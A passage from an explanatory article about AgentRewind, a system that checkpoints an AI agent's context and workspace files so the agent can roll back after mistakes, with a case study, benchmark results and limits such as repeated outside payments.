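Restoring a backup returns the files to an earlier state, but the agent's context still describes the later one. Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, avoids this mismatch by recording both the agent's context and any changes to its workspace files before each decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

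In one of their test cases, an agent destroyed files it needed. It had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, to test that the library rejected bad input, and had to stay unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with "repaired" versions.

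Without rewinding, the agent later made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents did not match the originals, and the agent finished with nine of ten requirements met. Another version restarted from the beginning after each failure. This restored the six files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

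Zhuang and colleagues ran the system on 82 engineering tasks, each with an ordered list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4, including versions with one part removed. Progress is the average share of requirements met before the first failure:

| Version | Tasks solved | Progress |
|---|---|---|
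| No rewinding | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% | 63.5% |

The last row is well below the first, so rewinding only the context was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's history then described files as they had been at the checkpoint, while the disk held the results of everything it had done since. The experiment deliberately created the same mismatch that occurred in the Gemini CLI and Terraform cases. Leaving out the note also made results worse, probably because the agent forgot what had gone wrong and did it again.

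Some of the advantage comes from the choice of tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built their own test from tasks in which ordinary tools make changes that those tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, the agent also received feedback when its work had failed. Without that feedback, an agent might not realise that it should rewind.

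AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It could have brought back Grigorev's overwritten state file, but not his database. Emails, payments and other effects on outside systems also remain after a rewind.

Rewinding can also lead an agent to repeat an outside action. Suppose an agent sends the $40 refund, gets stuck on a later step and rewinds to a point before the refund. Its restored context won't show the payment unless the note mentions it, so the agent may pay again. The log of outside actions therefore has to be stored where a rewind cannot change it, and the agent has to read it before continuing from a checkpoint.
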